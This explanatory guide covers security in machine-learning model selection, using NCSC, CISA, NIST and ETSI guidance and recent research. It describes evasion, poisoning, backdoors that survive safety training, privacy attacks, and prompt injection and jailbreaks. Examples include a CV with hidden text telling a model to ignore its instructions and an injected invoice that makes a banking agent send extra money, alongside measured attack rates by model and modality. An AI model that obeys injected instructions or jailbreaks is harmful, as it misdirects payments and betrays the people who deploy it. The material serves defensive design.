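# Choosing a machine-learning model with security in mind

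## What does a team choose when it picks a model, and why does security depend on it?

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a computer derives a rule from examples instead of a person writing it. To build a spam filter this way, a team collects emails that people have marked as spam or legitimate and runs a training program on them. The program adjusts a set of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the filter's output matches the human marks on nearly all the emails. The result is a model, a trained component that turns an input into a prediction, a text or an action. A spam filter is a classifier, which sorts inputs into categories. A language model, the kind behind chatbots, produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of one). Developers can also connect a language model to tools such as a mail account or a web browser, so that it can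 act as well as answer. The combination is called an agent.

Machine-learning systems face the usual threats to software, such as stolen passwords and unpatched servers. They also give attackers another target, the learned rule itself. An attacker can feed a trained model inputs it handles badly, tamper with the examples before training, or query the model until its answers reveal private information. How well these attacks work and how much damage they do depend a good deal on the choice of model, which teams usually make early.

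### One choice, several decisions

"Choosing a model" covers at least five decisions: the model's architecture, size, training data, training method and source. The architecture is the model's mathematical form. A decision tree, for instance, runs an input through a branching series of tests that a person can read, while a neural network passes it through layers of arithmetic that nobody can easily follow. Size is the number of weights. Together with the architecture, it sets the model's capacity, or how complex a pattern the model can represent. The training method includes the algorithm and its settings. As for the source, a team can train a model from scratch, fine-tune an existing one by training it further on the team's own data, run an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, or rent a hosted model, which stays on the provider's computers and which customers reach through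 an application programming interface (API).

The decisions constrain each other. A team that rents a hosted model also accepts the provider's architecture, size, data and training method, often without knowing what they are. A hospital with 300 scans of a rare condition has too few to train an image classifier from scratch (one rule of thumb is 1,000 images per category), so it is likely to use a model that someone else trained and inherit any flaws its maker left in it.

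*Machine learning principles*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) for developers and risk owners, divides the life of a machine-learning system into five stages. During design, the team decides what the system is for and works out who might attack it. During development, it gathers data, then trains and tests the model. In deployment, it makes the model available to users. In operation, it monitors and updates the system, sometimes by training the model further on what users send in. At the end of the system's life, the team archives or destroys the model. This last stage matters more than it would for a spreadsheet program, because an attacker who finds discarded weights may be able to infer facts about the training data.

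Model choice is part of both of the first two stages. The NCSC places it under development in these principles, and under design in the guidelines it published with its American counterpart in 2023. Both placements make sense. The decision to rent or train a model belongs in design because budgets and contracts depend on it, but a team often can't choose between two architectures until it has tried both on real data.

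### What attackers do to models

Security engineers sort harms into failures of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to some information can get it. Integrity means that the system does what its owners intend and that nobody has altered it. Availability means that it works when users need it. In the spam filter example, confidentiality fails if an outsider can recover private emails from the training set, integrity fails if a fraudster's message reaches the inbox, and availability fails if the filter blocks so much legitimate mail that the office switches it off. The terms differ slightly in machine-learning security. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks for the US standards body NIST, uses "privacy" instead of "confidentiality" and applies it to secrets about the model as well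 as to personal data.

Evasion is the attack that researchers have studied most. The attacker leaves the model alone and crafts an input that it gets wrong. In 2022 US federal prosecutors described a New Jersey man who got fake driver's licences past the identity service ID.me as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud, using various wigs to defeat the face check. The laboratory version is more exact. Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for an honest input and $t$ for the category that the attacker wants. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that solves

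$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert \delta \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta)=t,$$

which is to say the smallest alteration that produces the chosen mistake. For an image, $\delta$ can be too faint for a person to notice. Someone who holds the weights can compute which way to nudge each pixel. Someone who can only send queries has to search, but as Vassilev and colleagues report, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A third route is to build the attack against a substitute model and try it on the real one, which works surprisingly often because models trained for the same task tend to share weak spots.

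Real attackers seem to manage with simpler methods. The same catalogue describes a commercial phishing-page detector that passed 4,600 samples it was unsure about to human analysts. Researchers found 100 deliberate evasions among them, made by cropping, masking or blurring images without any optimisation. The mathematical attack is therefore best treated as a worst case. A team can use it to measure how far a model can be pushed, but it is little help in predicting what an average fraudster will try.

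Poisoning happens earlier, during training, when an attacker plants or alters examples so that the finished model misbehaves. Around 2016, several groups sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam classifier so that it would later let their malicious messages through. Microsoft released its chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and took it down in less than 24 hours, after interactions with users had poisoned it. Both systems kept training after release, which gave strangers an easy way to tamper with the training data. If training stops before release, the attacker has to reach the data sooner, for example by buying expired web domains that a public dataset still links to.

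Poisoning can give a model a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Researchers have poisoned face recognition systems so that sunglasses or earrings act as the trigger. Crude poisoning lowers a model's accuracy, so a team that watches its test scores will usually notice it. A backdoor is harder to detect because the model can score normally on test images that don't contain the trigger.

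Privacy attacks recover information about the training data. In the simplest, the attacker tries only to learn whether a given person's record was in the training set. That alone can reveal a diagnosis if the training data came from patients with a rare disease. Training lowers the model's error, or loss, on the records in the training set, so an unusually low loss on one person's record suggests that the record was there. In one efficient version of the attack, the attacker guesses "member" whenever the loss falls below the average loss on training examples.

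In model extraction, an attacker sends a hosted model many queries and trains an imitation on its answers. The imitation can be useful without having the same weights as the original. Researchers trained a copy of the model in the security firm Proofpoint's email protection system, studied the copy, and used what they learned to evade the real one. Attackers often use extraction this way, to prepare for an attack that works better with inside knowledge.

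### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Language models are vulnerable to all of these attacks and to two more that arise from the way people give them instructions. A developer writes instructions in plain language, the program adds the material for the task, and the model receives both as one stream of text.

In a prompt injection attack, someone places hostile instructions in text that a language model reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. One candidate uses hidden text in their CV to tell the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The model may follow these instructions without the recruiter ever seeing them.

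Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database can't treat the text as a command. David C argues that no equivalent exists for language models, because inside the model there are no separate categories of "instruction" and "data", only a next token to predict. Developers can mark off untrusted text, train models to give it less weight, or try to detect attacks, but these measures only make attacks less likely to succeed. Prompt injection against an agent is called agent hijacking, and the potential harm grows with the tools the agent can use. In David C's view, a team should assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to every tool the model can call.

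A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a model to ignore its developer's restrictions. The user might ask the model to play a character who has no rules, or might translate a forbidden request into a language that the developer's safety training barely covered. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in the CV case, where the attacker may never use the system. The terms overlap in practice. Vassilev and colleagues call the CV type "indirect" prompt injection and use "direct" prompt injection for some attacks by the user, so a product that advertises protection against "prompt injection" may deal with either kind.

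The distinction matters for model choice because different products are exposed to different attackers. A public chatbot with no tools and no outside documents is exposed to jailbreaks. When an assistant reads incoming mail for a trusted employee, the risk comes mostly from the mail rather than the employee.

### Why a flawed model is hard to repair

Suppose a bank downloads a pre-trained language model, fine-tunes it to sort customer complaints, and discovers three months after launch that an odd phrase makes it file any complaint as resolved. If a programmer had hidden that rule in ordinary code, a colleague could find and delete the line and ship the correction the same day. In the model, the behaviour arises from the combined effect of a great many weights, and nobody can say with much confidence which ones are responsible.

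Fine-tuning again on clean examples may not remove the backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors in pre-trained models survived both fine-tuning and additional safety training. Starting over from a different base model is more reliable, but the bank then has to repeat the fine-tuning and testing, which were most of the work it did after downloading the first model. The NCSC advises developers to treat even a retrained version of the same model as a new one, since it can give quite different results, particularly on cases at the edge of what the old one could handle. Removing one customer's records from a model is similarly difficult. The exact method is to retrain without them, from scratch or from a saved intermediate version. Approximate methods take less computation but come with weaker guarantees.

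Other work suggests that the bank's trouble is typical. In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) sort the weaknesses of generative AI systems into 31 classes and conclude that many can be only partially patched. They rate weaknesses in training data as the greatest overall risk. This matters for model choice because a team that adopts someone else's model also adopts its training data. CERT/CC, a US centre that catalogues software vulnerabilities, has issued a notice about neural networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method. According to the notice, the flaw is in the algorithm itself, and an adversary who can interact with such a model can always fool it.

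"Always" covers both a model that gives way after ten attempts and one that gives way after ten million. A team choosing between them would want to know which is which, but the notice acknowledges that the amount of interaction an attacker needs is often unclear. Apostol Vassilev of NIST recently proved, using logic related to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that no finite set of safety rules can withstand every possible prompt attack, though the proof does not show attackers how to find the prompts that work. Digital Watch's *New NIST study reveals inherent weaknesses in AI defences* reports NIST's view that developers can still harden their systems and should aim to make attacks harder and more expensive.

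A team can therefore repair a model only partly, and doing so is usually more expensive than repairing code. This is the main reason to involve security before choosing a model, when changing course takes only a few meetings.

### The 2023 Guidelines and their six considerations

The best-known official advice on the choice is NCSC and CISA's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, published in 2023. CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Agencies from 16 other countries, including Germany, Japan, Nigeria and Singapore, endorsed the document, and its contributors included Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The guidelines are voluntary. They cover all types of machine learning, so the same advice has to apply to both decision trees and chatbots. They are based on the broader principle of "secure by design", under which a product's maker takes responsibility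 for its security.

Before a team compares any models, the agencies want it to be confident that AI is the right tool for the task. They also want a threat model, a written account of who might attack the system, how, and with what consequences. They then list six things that a team will probably need to consider:

1. The complexity of the model, meaning its architecture and number of parameters. Complexity affects how much training data the model needs and how robust it is when inputs change. (The NCSC argues elsewhere that more capacity than the data can support is a risk in itself.)
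2. How well the model fits the use, and how feasible it would be to adapt it, for example by fine-tuning.
3. The ability to align, interpret and explain its outputs: to bring them into line with what the developer intends, and to account for them afterwards to a debugger, an auditor or a regulator. The agencies see possible benefits here in simpler and more transparent models.
4. The training data, including its size, integrity, quality, sensitivity, age, relevance and diversity. Integrity bears on poisoning, and sensitivity on how much a privacy attack could expose.
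5. The value of hardening and privacy techniques. Adversarial training, the agencies' example of hardening, adds hostile inputs with their correct labels to the training data. Differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn about a single record, is one of the privacy techniques.
6. Provenance, the documented origin of the model, its training data and the tools that went into it.

Every attack described above involves at least one of the six factors on this list, and a team that considered them all would be unlikely to overlook a whole category of risk. But NCSC and CISA don't explain how to weigh the factors. They set no thresholds or order of priority, and they don't say what to do when two factors conflict. They ask only that the team use its threat model to inform the decision and reassess that decision as research advances.

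The six considerations often favor different models. Suppose an insurer that wants to flag suspicious claims is choosing between a small decision tree trained on its own records and a large hosted language model. The tree is easy to explain, and the insurer knows exactly where it came from. The language model may fit the job better because it can read the free-text part of a claim, which the tree can't. Its provider may also have spent far more on hardening than the insurer could, but the insurer knows almost nothing about its training data. Two competent people could weigh the six considerations honestly and choose different models.

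Some of this vagueness is unavoidable. A document meant for every kind of machine learning in 18 countries could hardly specify in advance how much each factor should count. Similarly, Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend a tolerable level of risk because it depends too heavily on the application. Still, several of the open points are questions of fact that experiments can help answer: whether simpler models resist attack better, how much hardening reduces accuracy, and whether a downloaded model is riskier than a rented one. Others depend on the team's own circumstances, especially who would want to attack the system and how much harm the organisation could absorb if they succeeded.

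## What must be settled before candidate models are compared?

NCSC and CISA put two jobs ahead of the six considerations: writing the threat model and deciding whether the task needs machine learning. In a hypothetical example, a company receives about 2,000 invoices a month by email from 400 suppliers. It wants software that reads each invoice, extracts the supplier, amount, due date and bank account, and prepares a payment for an accounts clerk to approve.

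### A threat model for the invoice system

A threat model begins with the assets, the things an attacker would want to steal, alter or disrupt. Here the main asset is the money in the company's bank account. The supplier file, which holds bank details and agreed prices, also matters, as does the company's ability to pay on time, since unpaid suppliers stop delivering.

The next step is to identify the attackers and the access each of them has. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes attackers by their position, their knowledge of the system, their goal and their persistence. An attacker can attempt prompt injection from entirely outside the system, for example by sending text to an invoice mailbox, which exists to receive messages from outsiders.

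| Attacker | Access | Likely attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger | Can email the invoice mailbox | A forged invoice, or hidden instructions in a harmless-looking one |
| Criminal in control of a supplier's mailbox | Can write from a genuine address and copy genuine invoices | A real invoice with a new bank account |
| Dishonest employee | Can see draft payments and correct the system's readings | False corrections, which do lasting damage if the system learns from them |
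| Someone in the model's supply chain | Can alter the model or its training data before the company gets it | A backdoor |

How much these people know is harder to settle. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026), a study of prompt injection, assumes an attacker who controls one channel, such as a single email, and has no access to the weights or the developer's instructions. But this attacker can query the agent as often as they like and see every response. The stranger in the table gets much less feedback, learning only whether money arrives. However, if the company uses a popular hosted model and the stranger guesses which one, they can rent the same model and test attacks on it.

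The description of the entry points needs more detail than "email". They include the body of the message, the attached PDF (including any text too small or pale for a person to see), the file name, the clerk's corrections and each update to the model.

To work out the consequences, the NCSC suggests asking what would happen to the wider system if the model's error rate suddenly rose, and how anyone would notice, since nobody can rely on the model to report the problem. In the invoice system, suppliers would soon complain about ordinary errors, but a careful attack might prompt no complaints. *CoDeL* (2026), which concerns defences for agents, includes a test case in which a banking agent reads a notice of a rent increase. The attacker leaves the genuine instruction alone and adds a false correction to one date, which seems to justify a small extra payment for arrears. If the attack works,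 the agent updates the rent correctly and then sends the extra money, and a reviewer would find both steps plausible.

Cryptographic signatures on payments don't solve this, because a valid payment can still be one that nobody wanted. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a study of attacks on Google's Agent Payments Protocol, points out that signed mandates protect the execution of a payment but not the reasoning that led to it.

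The last entry is the tolerable loss, and only the business can supply it. The finance director might decide that the company can absorb €5,000 a year in misdirected payments but could not absorb a single loss of €100,000, and that a day's delay is acceptable but a week's is not. It helps to set separate limits for accidents and attacks. A model that misreads one ordinary invoice in 500 may be good enough. A model that a stranger can steer once in 500 attempts probably isn't, because the stranger can send 500 emails. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

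$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{500}\right)^{500}\approx 63\%.$$

### Does the task need machine learning?

Official bodies increasingly expect organisations to document their decision on whether to create an AI system. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from the European standards body ETSI, requires developers and operators who are making this decision to record the problem they want to solve, the security risks of using AI for it, and how they would reduce those risks.

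*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by agencies from seven countries, including CISA, gives more detailed advice. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment such as dams and generators. The agencies tell operators to consider whether an established capability already meets their needs before pursuing anything more complex and novel. The comparison should cover security, performance, complexity, cost and physical safety. It should also cover whether the organisation can maintain an AI system and protect the extra hardware and software it brings.

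The document's worked example is weaker than its advice. A fictional operator wants 30 days' warning of generator failures, and aims to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. But the stated goal already specifies an "AI-powered" solution, and the example offers no alternative, such as replacing parts on a fixed schedule. The only risk listed there is that equipment might be replaced too early. The list omits failures that the system misses or that an attacker hides. A team that borrows the format should add at least one option without AI and at least one risk from an attacker.

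CISA and its partners also warn that language models almost certainly should not make decisions about physical safety in industrial plants. This doesn't rule out using a language model for invoices, and they say such models are usually found on business networks. But the advice to look at established methods first also applies to an accounts department.

The established way to read invoices is with fixed rules. A programmer writes a template for each supplier, which might specify that the total is the number to the right of "Amount due". When a supplier changes its layout, the template usually finds nothing and the invoice goes to a clerk. A small classifier, trained on the company's past invoices to label each item on the page as a total, a due date, an account number or none of these, can often cope with a layout that has shifted a little. A language model can read a layout it has never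 seen, in several languages, and take account of a note such as "less the credit agreed in March". Research on electricity invoices has moved in the same direction. Sánchez and Cuervo Londoño published a method in 2024 based on a "bag of words", which records the words present but ignores their order, and *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* (2026) applies language models to the same task.

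Fixed rules have security advantages. There is no training data to poison, and a sentence hidden in an invoice has no effect on a program that looks only for a number in a known place. But fixed rules don't stop forgery. A criminal who copies a supplier's layout and changes the account number can fool a template as well as a classifier or a language model, so a company that rejects AI still has to deal with this fraud.

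Whether rules are enough depends largely on how the invoices are distributed among suppliers. Suppose 40 of the 400 suppliers send 1,400 of the 2,000 invoices. Forty templates would then cover most of the work, leaving a clerk or a model to read the other 600. At four minutes each, a clerk would need 40 hours a month. Some companies would pay for those hours to keep a language model away from their payments. Companies with thousands of small suppliers don't have that option, because templates would leave too many invoices for clerks to read.

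### Measuring what an attacker can reach

The threat model lists the entry points, but a list doesn't show whether one design is more exposed than another. Security researchers developed the idea of an attack surface to make that comparison. *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* (Howard, Pincus and Wing) proposed comparing versions of a system by counting opportunities for attack instead of known bugs. *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007) turned the idea into a systematic measurement, and *An Attack Surface Metric* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) presented it in a software engineering journal.

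Under the 2007 definition, an attack surface has three parts. $M$ is the set of entry and exit points, the pieces of a program through which data comes in or goes out. $C$ is the set of channels, such as network connections, by which an outsider can reach the system. $I$ is the set of untrusted data items: files, database records and other stored data that the system reads or writes and an outsider can also use. Each item counts in proportion to the damage $d$ that an attacker could do with it, divided by the effort $e$ of getting the access it requires:

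$$\left\langle\ \sum_{m\in M}\frac{d(m)}{e(m)},\quad \sum_{c\in C}\frac{d(c)}{e(c)},\quad \sum_{i\in I}\frac{d(i)}{e(i)}\ \right\rangle$$

Manadhata and colleagues tried this on two mail servers, Courier and Cyrus. A piece of Courier that runs with full control of the machine (damage 5) and that anyone can reach without logging in (effort 1) adds 5 to the first sum. The same piece behind a login (effort 3) adds only 5/3. For code, channels and stored data, Cyrus scored ⟨383.6, 3.25, 66.5⟩ and Courier scored ⟨522.0, 2.25, 72.1⟩. (The terms printed for Courier's first sum add up to about 474, which doesn't change the ranking.) Cyrus is less exposed through its code and stored data but more exposed through its channels, so the buyer has to decide which matters most.

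The weights are a matter of judgement, and they can change the result. When the researchers varied them for two file-transfer servers, one set of weights gave 350 for ProFTPD and 445 for Wu-FTPD, while another reversed the order, giving 1,785 for ProFTPD and 1,672 for Wu-FTPD. They also caution that a large attack surface means an attacker can probably exploit any flaws with less effort and do more damage, not that the code has many flaws.

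Applied to the invoice system, the same approach means listing what each option reads, what it produces and what it can touch.

| | Fixed rules | Small classifier | Language model with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | Text at known places in known layouts | All the text on the page | The whole message and its attachments, including hidden text |
| Produces | Four fields, or an error | Four fields, each with a confidence score | Any text, including commands to its tools |
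| Can touch | Draft payments | Draft payments | Draft payments, and perhaps the supplier file and outgoing mail |

Suppose drafting a payment has a damage value of 3, sending mail in the company's name 2, and editing a supplier's bank details 5. Anyone can email an invoice, so the effort is 1 for each. If we count only these exit points, the rules and the classifier score 3 each, and a language model with all three tools scores 10. Without the tools for sending mail and editing bank details, the language model also scores 3.

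So the metric is good at showing how additional tools increase a system's exposure to attack. But it also gives a language model that can only draft payments the same score as a template, which can't be right. In ordinary software, the form of the data limits what an attacker can do with it. For example, Manadhata and colleagues consider a file more dangerous than an entry in the Windows registry because a file can contain executable code. A template treats an email as inert text, but a language model might act on any sentence in it as an instruction, so for the model an email belongs with the executable files. A team can raise the damage value to reflect this, but any number it picks will be rough, because one text channel can carry an unlimited variety of instructions.

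Experiments have found large differences that a count of channels would miss. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection against agents, reports that an attack with the same malicious goal could be much more effective when it arrived through a channel that the system implicitly treated as a source of instructions. Success also depends on the model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models, with success rates from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least. At those rates, an attacker would need about 200 attempts on average against the most resistant model and 12 against the least, even if both had the same tools. The organisers let attackers see the whole conversation, so a stranger emailing invoices would probably need more attempts. A team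 could put such figures into the effort term, but it would have to get them by testing because it can't work them out from the design alone.

### Abilities that nobody uses

A general-purpose model usually has abilities that the task doesn't need. Provision 5.1.3-1.2 of ETSI's standard requires developers to manage the risks of "superfluous functionalities" where more functionality leads to more risk, but it doesn't require them to remove the extra abilities. ETSI gives the example of a multimodal model, which accepts images or sound as well as text, in a system that uses only one type of input. In the invoice system, image input may be useful because some suppliers send scans, but audio input has no purpose.

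The evidence is mixed on whether accepting an extra kind of input makes a model easier to jailbreak. In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 363 harmful scenarios, once as text alone and once with an image, in English and in Mexican Spanish. Human raters judged 26.0% of the text attacks successful and 24.4% of those with images, and the researchers found no clear overall effect. The difference was clear in English only for Pixtral Large, which was more vulnerable to text alone, but in Spanish it was clear for all four models.

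Attacks designed around images can succeed much more often than text attacks. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that requests hidden in a visual code succeeded 40.9% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 10.7% for an equivalent code in text. In *SafeMT* (2025), all but one of the models behaved more safely on text-only questions than on multimodal ones.

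Attaching a blank image to a request can change whether a model refuses it. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) added a plain white image to harmless and harmful requests and tested 17 open-weight models, some with reasoning both on and off, which gave 22 settings. The image clearly changed how readily the model refused in 17 of them, making it stricter in ten and looser in seven. One version of LLaVA-1.5 went from refusing 61.8% of harmful requests to refusing 29.3%, while Qwen3-VL-2B went from refusing 40.0% of harmless requests to refusing 74.1%. Testing such a model with text alone may therefore mislead a team about how it behaves when users attach images.

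Results for audio are also mixed. In *Now You Hear Me* (2026), a jailbreak succeeded more often when spoken than when written on GPT-4o Realtime (57.9% against 44.4% on one set of requests) and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but less often on Qwen2.5-Omni. In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026) raised the average success rate on ten open models from 7% to 46% by trying different accents, emotions and speaking rates until one worked. They did not test a text version, so their result shows that audio can be exploited, but not that it is more vulnerable than text.

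Prompt injection is the bigger concern for the invoice system, and it seems to work less well through images and sound than through text. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues converted untrusted text into pictures before ten models read it. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks, this cut the success rate of standard attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro from 83.1% to 41.5%. Converting text to speech also helped on the two audio models they tried. They believe this is because developers train models to follow instructions mostly in text. To support this, they fine-tuned three models on harmless instructions in picture form, and image attacks then succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often. The protection varies a lot between models. On banking tasks, the success rate of the strongest attacks the team could assemble fell from 97.6% to 9.5% on Claude Haiku 4.5, but only from 100% to 97.8% on Gemini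 3.1 Flash Lite.

An additional image channel can still add risk, because an attacker who can use both text and images can choose whichever works better or combine them. In the Windows tasks of *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), injections against a GPT-5.2 agent succeeded 1% of the time through images alone, 28% through text alone and 35% through both together. Adding images to text therefore raised the attacker's success rate by seven percentage points, even though images alone rarely worked. A team deciding whether to leave an ability switched on needs to compare attack success with and without it, but few studies make this comparison.

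The company should switch off audio input for the invoice system, or choose a model without it. The choice is harder for scanned invoices. The company could avoid image input by running scans through a separate text-recognition program, but any hostile instruction in a scan would then reach the model as text, the form it is most likely to obey. If the model reads the scan directly, the injection may be weaker, but the model could misread the bank account number. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues warn that models reading from images are most likely to make mistakes on exact strings of characters, and that such mistakes can look like confident answers.

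## Are simpler models more secure than complex ones?

A template for reading invoices has no learned weights, a small classifier may have a few thousand, and a language model has billions. Principle 2.4 of the NCSC's *Machine learning principles* leans toward simpler models. It tells teams to justify their model's complexity, compare several architectures on their own data, and start with classical, easily interpreted methods instead of the latest deep learning. A team should use a neural network only if the project requires one.

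The NCSC warns that a model with too much capacity for its dataset may be easier to exploit, even if it does well in tests. Such a model is more likely to memorise training data, gives attackers room to hide malware, and may behave unreliably on a larger share of possible inputs if the training data doesn't cover them. The NCSC doesn't estimate the size of these effects. Too little capacity for the task is also a problem, but testing usually exposes it because the model performs poorly. The first edition of the advice, NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), came out three months before ChatGPT, and the current version still seems to be written for ordinary classifiers.

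### Memorised training data

The claim about memorisation has the best evidence of the three. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gave the definition that most later work starts from. A string is extractable with $k$ tokens of context if the training data contains some $k$-token passage followed by that string, and the model produces exactly that string when prompted with the passage and made to pick its most likely token at every step (greedy decoding). For example, if the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable.

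The researchers prompted four GPT-Neo models, with 125 million to 6 billion weights, with passages from their training set and counted how often each model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. Every tenfold increase in size raised the share of passages reproduced by 19 percentage points. To test whether larger models were just better at guessing, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which were trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages and a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%, so most of the difference must be due to memorization. These percentages don't describe the training set as a whole, because the sample deliberately over-represented passages that occur many times. Repeated passages were much more likely to be extracted, and longer prompts also made extraction much more likely. The largest model reproduced 33% of the sequences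 with 50 tokens of context and 65% with 450.

*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) reports a similar rise in memorisation with model size in several families of open models, but the rate differs a lot between families, and a more capable model doesn't necessarily memorise more. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) discounts text that a model could have produced without seeing that passage. For short names, this removed up to 90% of the apparent cases of memorisation. The number of truly memorised sequences still grew with model size, but they generally made up a smaller share of the sequences that could be extracted.

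Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, took a different approach and measured how much a model can store. They trained small models on random tokens, where there is no pattern to learn and memory is the only way to predict anything. A set of $N$ sequences, each of $S$ tokens drawn from a vocabulary of $V$, contains exactly $NS\log_2 V$ bits of information. After training, the researchers calculated how many bits it would take to write down the same data with the model's help. The difference is what the model has memorised:

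$$\text{memorised bits} = NS\log_2 V - \left(-\log_2 p_{\text{model}}(\text{data})\right)$$

Each sequence has 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it holds $64 \times 11 = 704$ bits. As the dataset grew, the total amount memorised rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million weights memorised at most about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 35,700 sequences. Across model sizes, the limit was around 3.6 bits per weight.

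That figure is accurate only to within a factor of a few. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares it with an earlier estimate of 2 bits, based on invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits in an experiment with random labels. In all of these studies, capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

The ceiling matters in relation to the amount of training data. At 3.6 bits per weight, an 8-billion-weight model can hold about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on 15 trillion tokens, or around 7 terabytes, so it can hold roughly 0.05% of that amount. They predict that membership inference based on the model's loss does no better than guessing for the average passage in such a training set. They also tested the effect of data directly by making the training set of a 1.5-billion-weight model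 nine times larger. The attack's F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which guessing scores 0.5 here) dropped from 0.96 to 0.55.

However, an average reveals little about the risk to an individual customer. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) stresses that models memorise only some of their training data. It cites estimates of 0.1% to 10% of training sequences and points out that studies based on greedy decoding miss a lot of memorised text, because a model may produce a memorised passage on the fifth attempt rather than the first.

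The danger is greatest when a team trains a large model on a small private dataset. Suppose the company with 2,000 invoices a month fine-tunes a billion-weight model on a year's worth, and each invoice contains 1,000 bits that can't be predicted from the others. Those bits total 24 million, less than 1% of the 3.6 billion that the model could store. Earlier training already fills much of that space, but the company should still assume that any invoice could end up in the weights. The NCSC's warning is right in this case, and it applies even if the model performs perfectly.

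Classical methods can also expose their training data. A nearest-neighbour classifier, one of the simplest machine-learning models, stores the entire training set and gives each new input the label of the most similar stored examples. Anyone who steals the model therefore has the data. A decision tree that keeps branching until every training record has its own leaf is not much better.

### Room for malware

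A weight is a number in a file, and the last few bits of a 32-bit weight hardly affect the network's output. Researchers have shown that someone can overwrite those bits with the bytes of a malicious program and leave the network nearly as accurate as before. Morris and colleagues found that going from 16-bit to 32-bit weights, which doubles the size of the file, raised the information memorised per weight only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, which suggests that much of the extra space is spare. With one spare byte per weight, an image classifier with 25 million weights has room for 25 megabytes of hidden code, which is larger than most malware.

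Malware hidden in a model's weights is probably not a major consideration when choosing a model. The hidden bytes do nothing until another program extracts and runs them, and an attacker who already has a program running on the machine could usually just download the malware. Hiding it in the weights mainly helps to get it past scanners. Some model file formats are a more direct danger because they can run code as soon as someone opens the file, regardless of the model's capacity. Almost any neural network has enough room for malware, so choosing one with 1 billion weights over one with 7 billion does not reduce the risk of hidden malware. Only very small models, such as a short decision tree, lack the room.

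### The law of robustness

The NCSC's remaining claim, about unreliable behaviour, runs into a theorem that points the other way. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, studied how many weights a model needs if it is to fit its training data smoothly. "Smoothly" refers to the Lipschitz constant, the steepest rate at which the output can change as the input changes. A low constant is good for security because it means that no small alteration, however clever, can move the output far. For a model $f$ with $p$ weights that closely fits $n$ training examples, each described by $d$ numbers, the law says that

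$$\text{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. To bring the right-hand side down to about 1, the model needs on the order of $nd$ weights. Merely fitting the data takes only about $n$.

In outline, the proof starts with one function with Lipschitz constant $L$, chosen before seeing the data, and examples labeled +1 or −1 at random. In many dimensions, a smooth function is almost constant over most of the input space, so it can hardly fit both labels. The chance that it fits all $n$ examples is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ adjustable weights can represent roughly $e^p$ different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$. Rearranging this gives the law.

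For example, MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 28 × 28 pixels, so $n = 60{,}000$ and $d = 784$. A model with 60,000 weights has a Lipschitz constant of at least about $\sqrt{784} = 28$. With 3 million weights the bound falls to about 4, and with 47 million it falls to about 1. The small model must therefore have places where a change to the input affects the output as much as a change about 28 times larger could in the largest model. An attacker computing the smallest successful alteration would look for those places.

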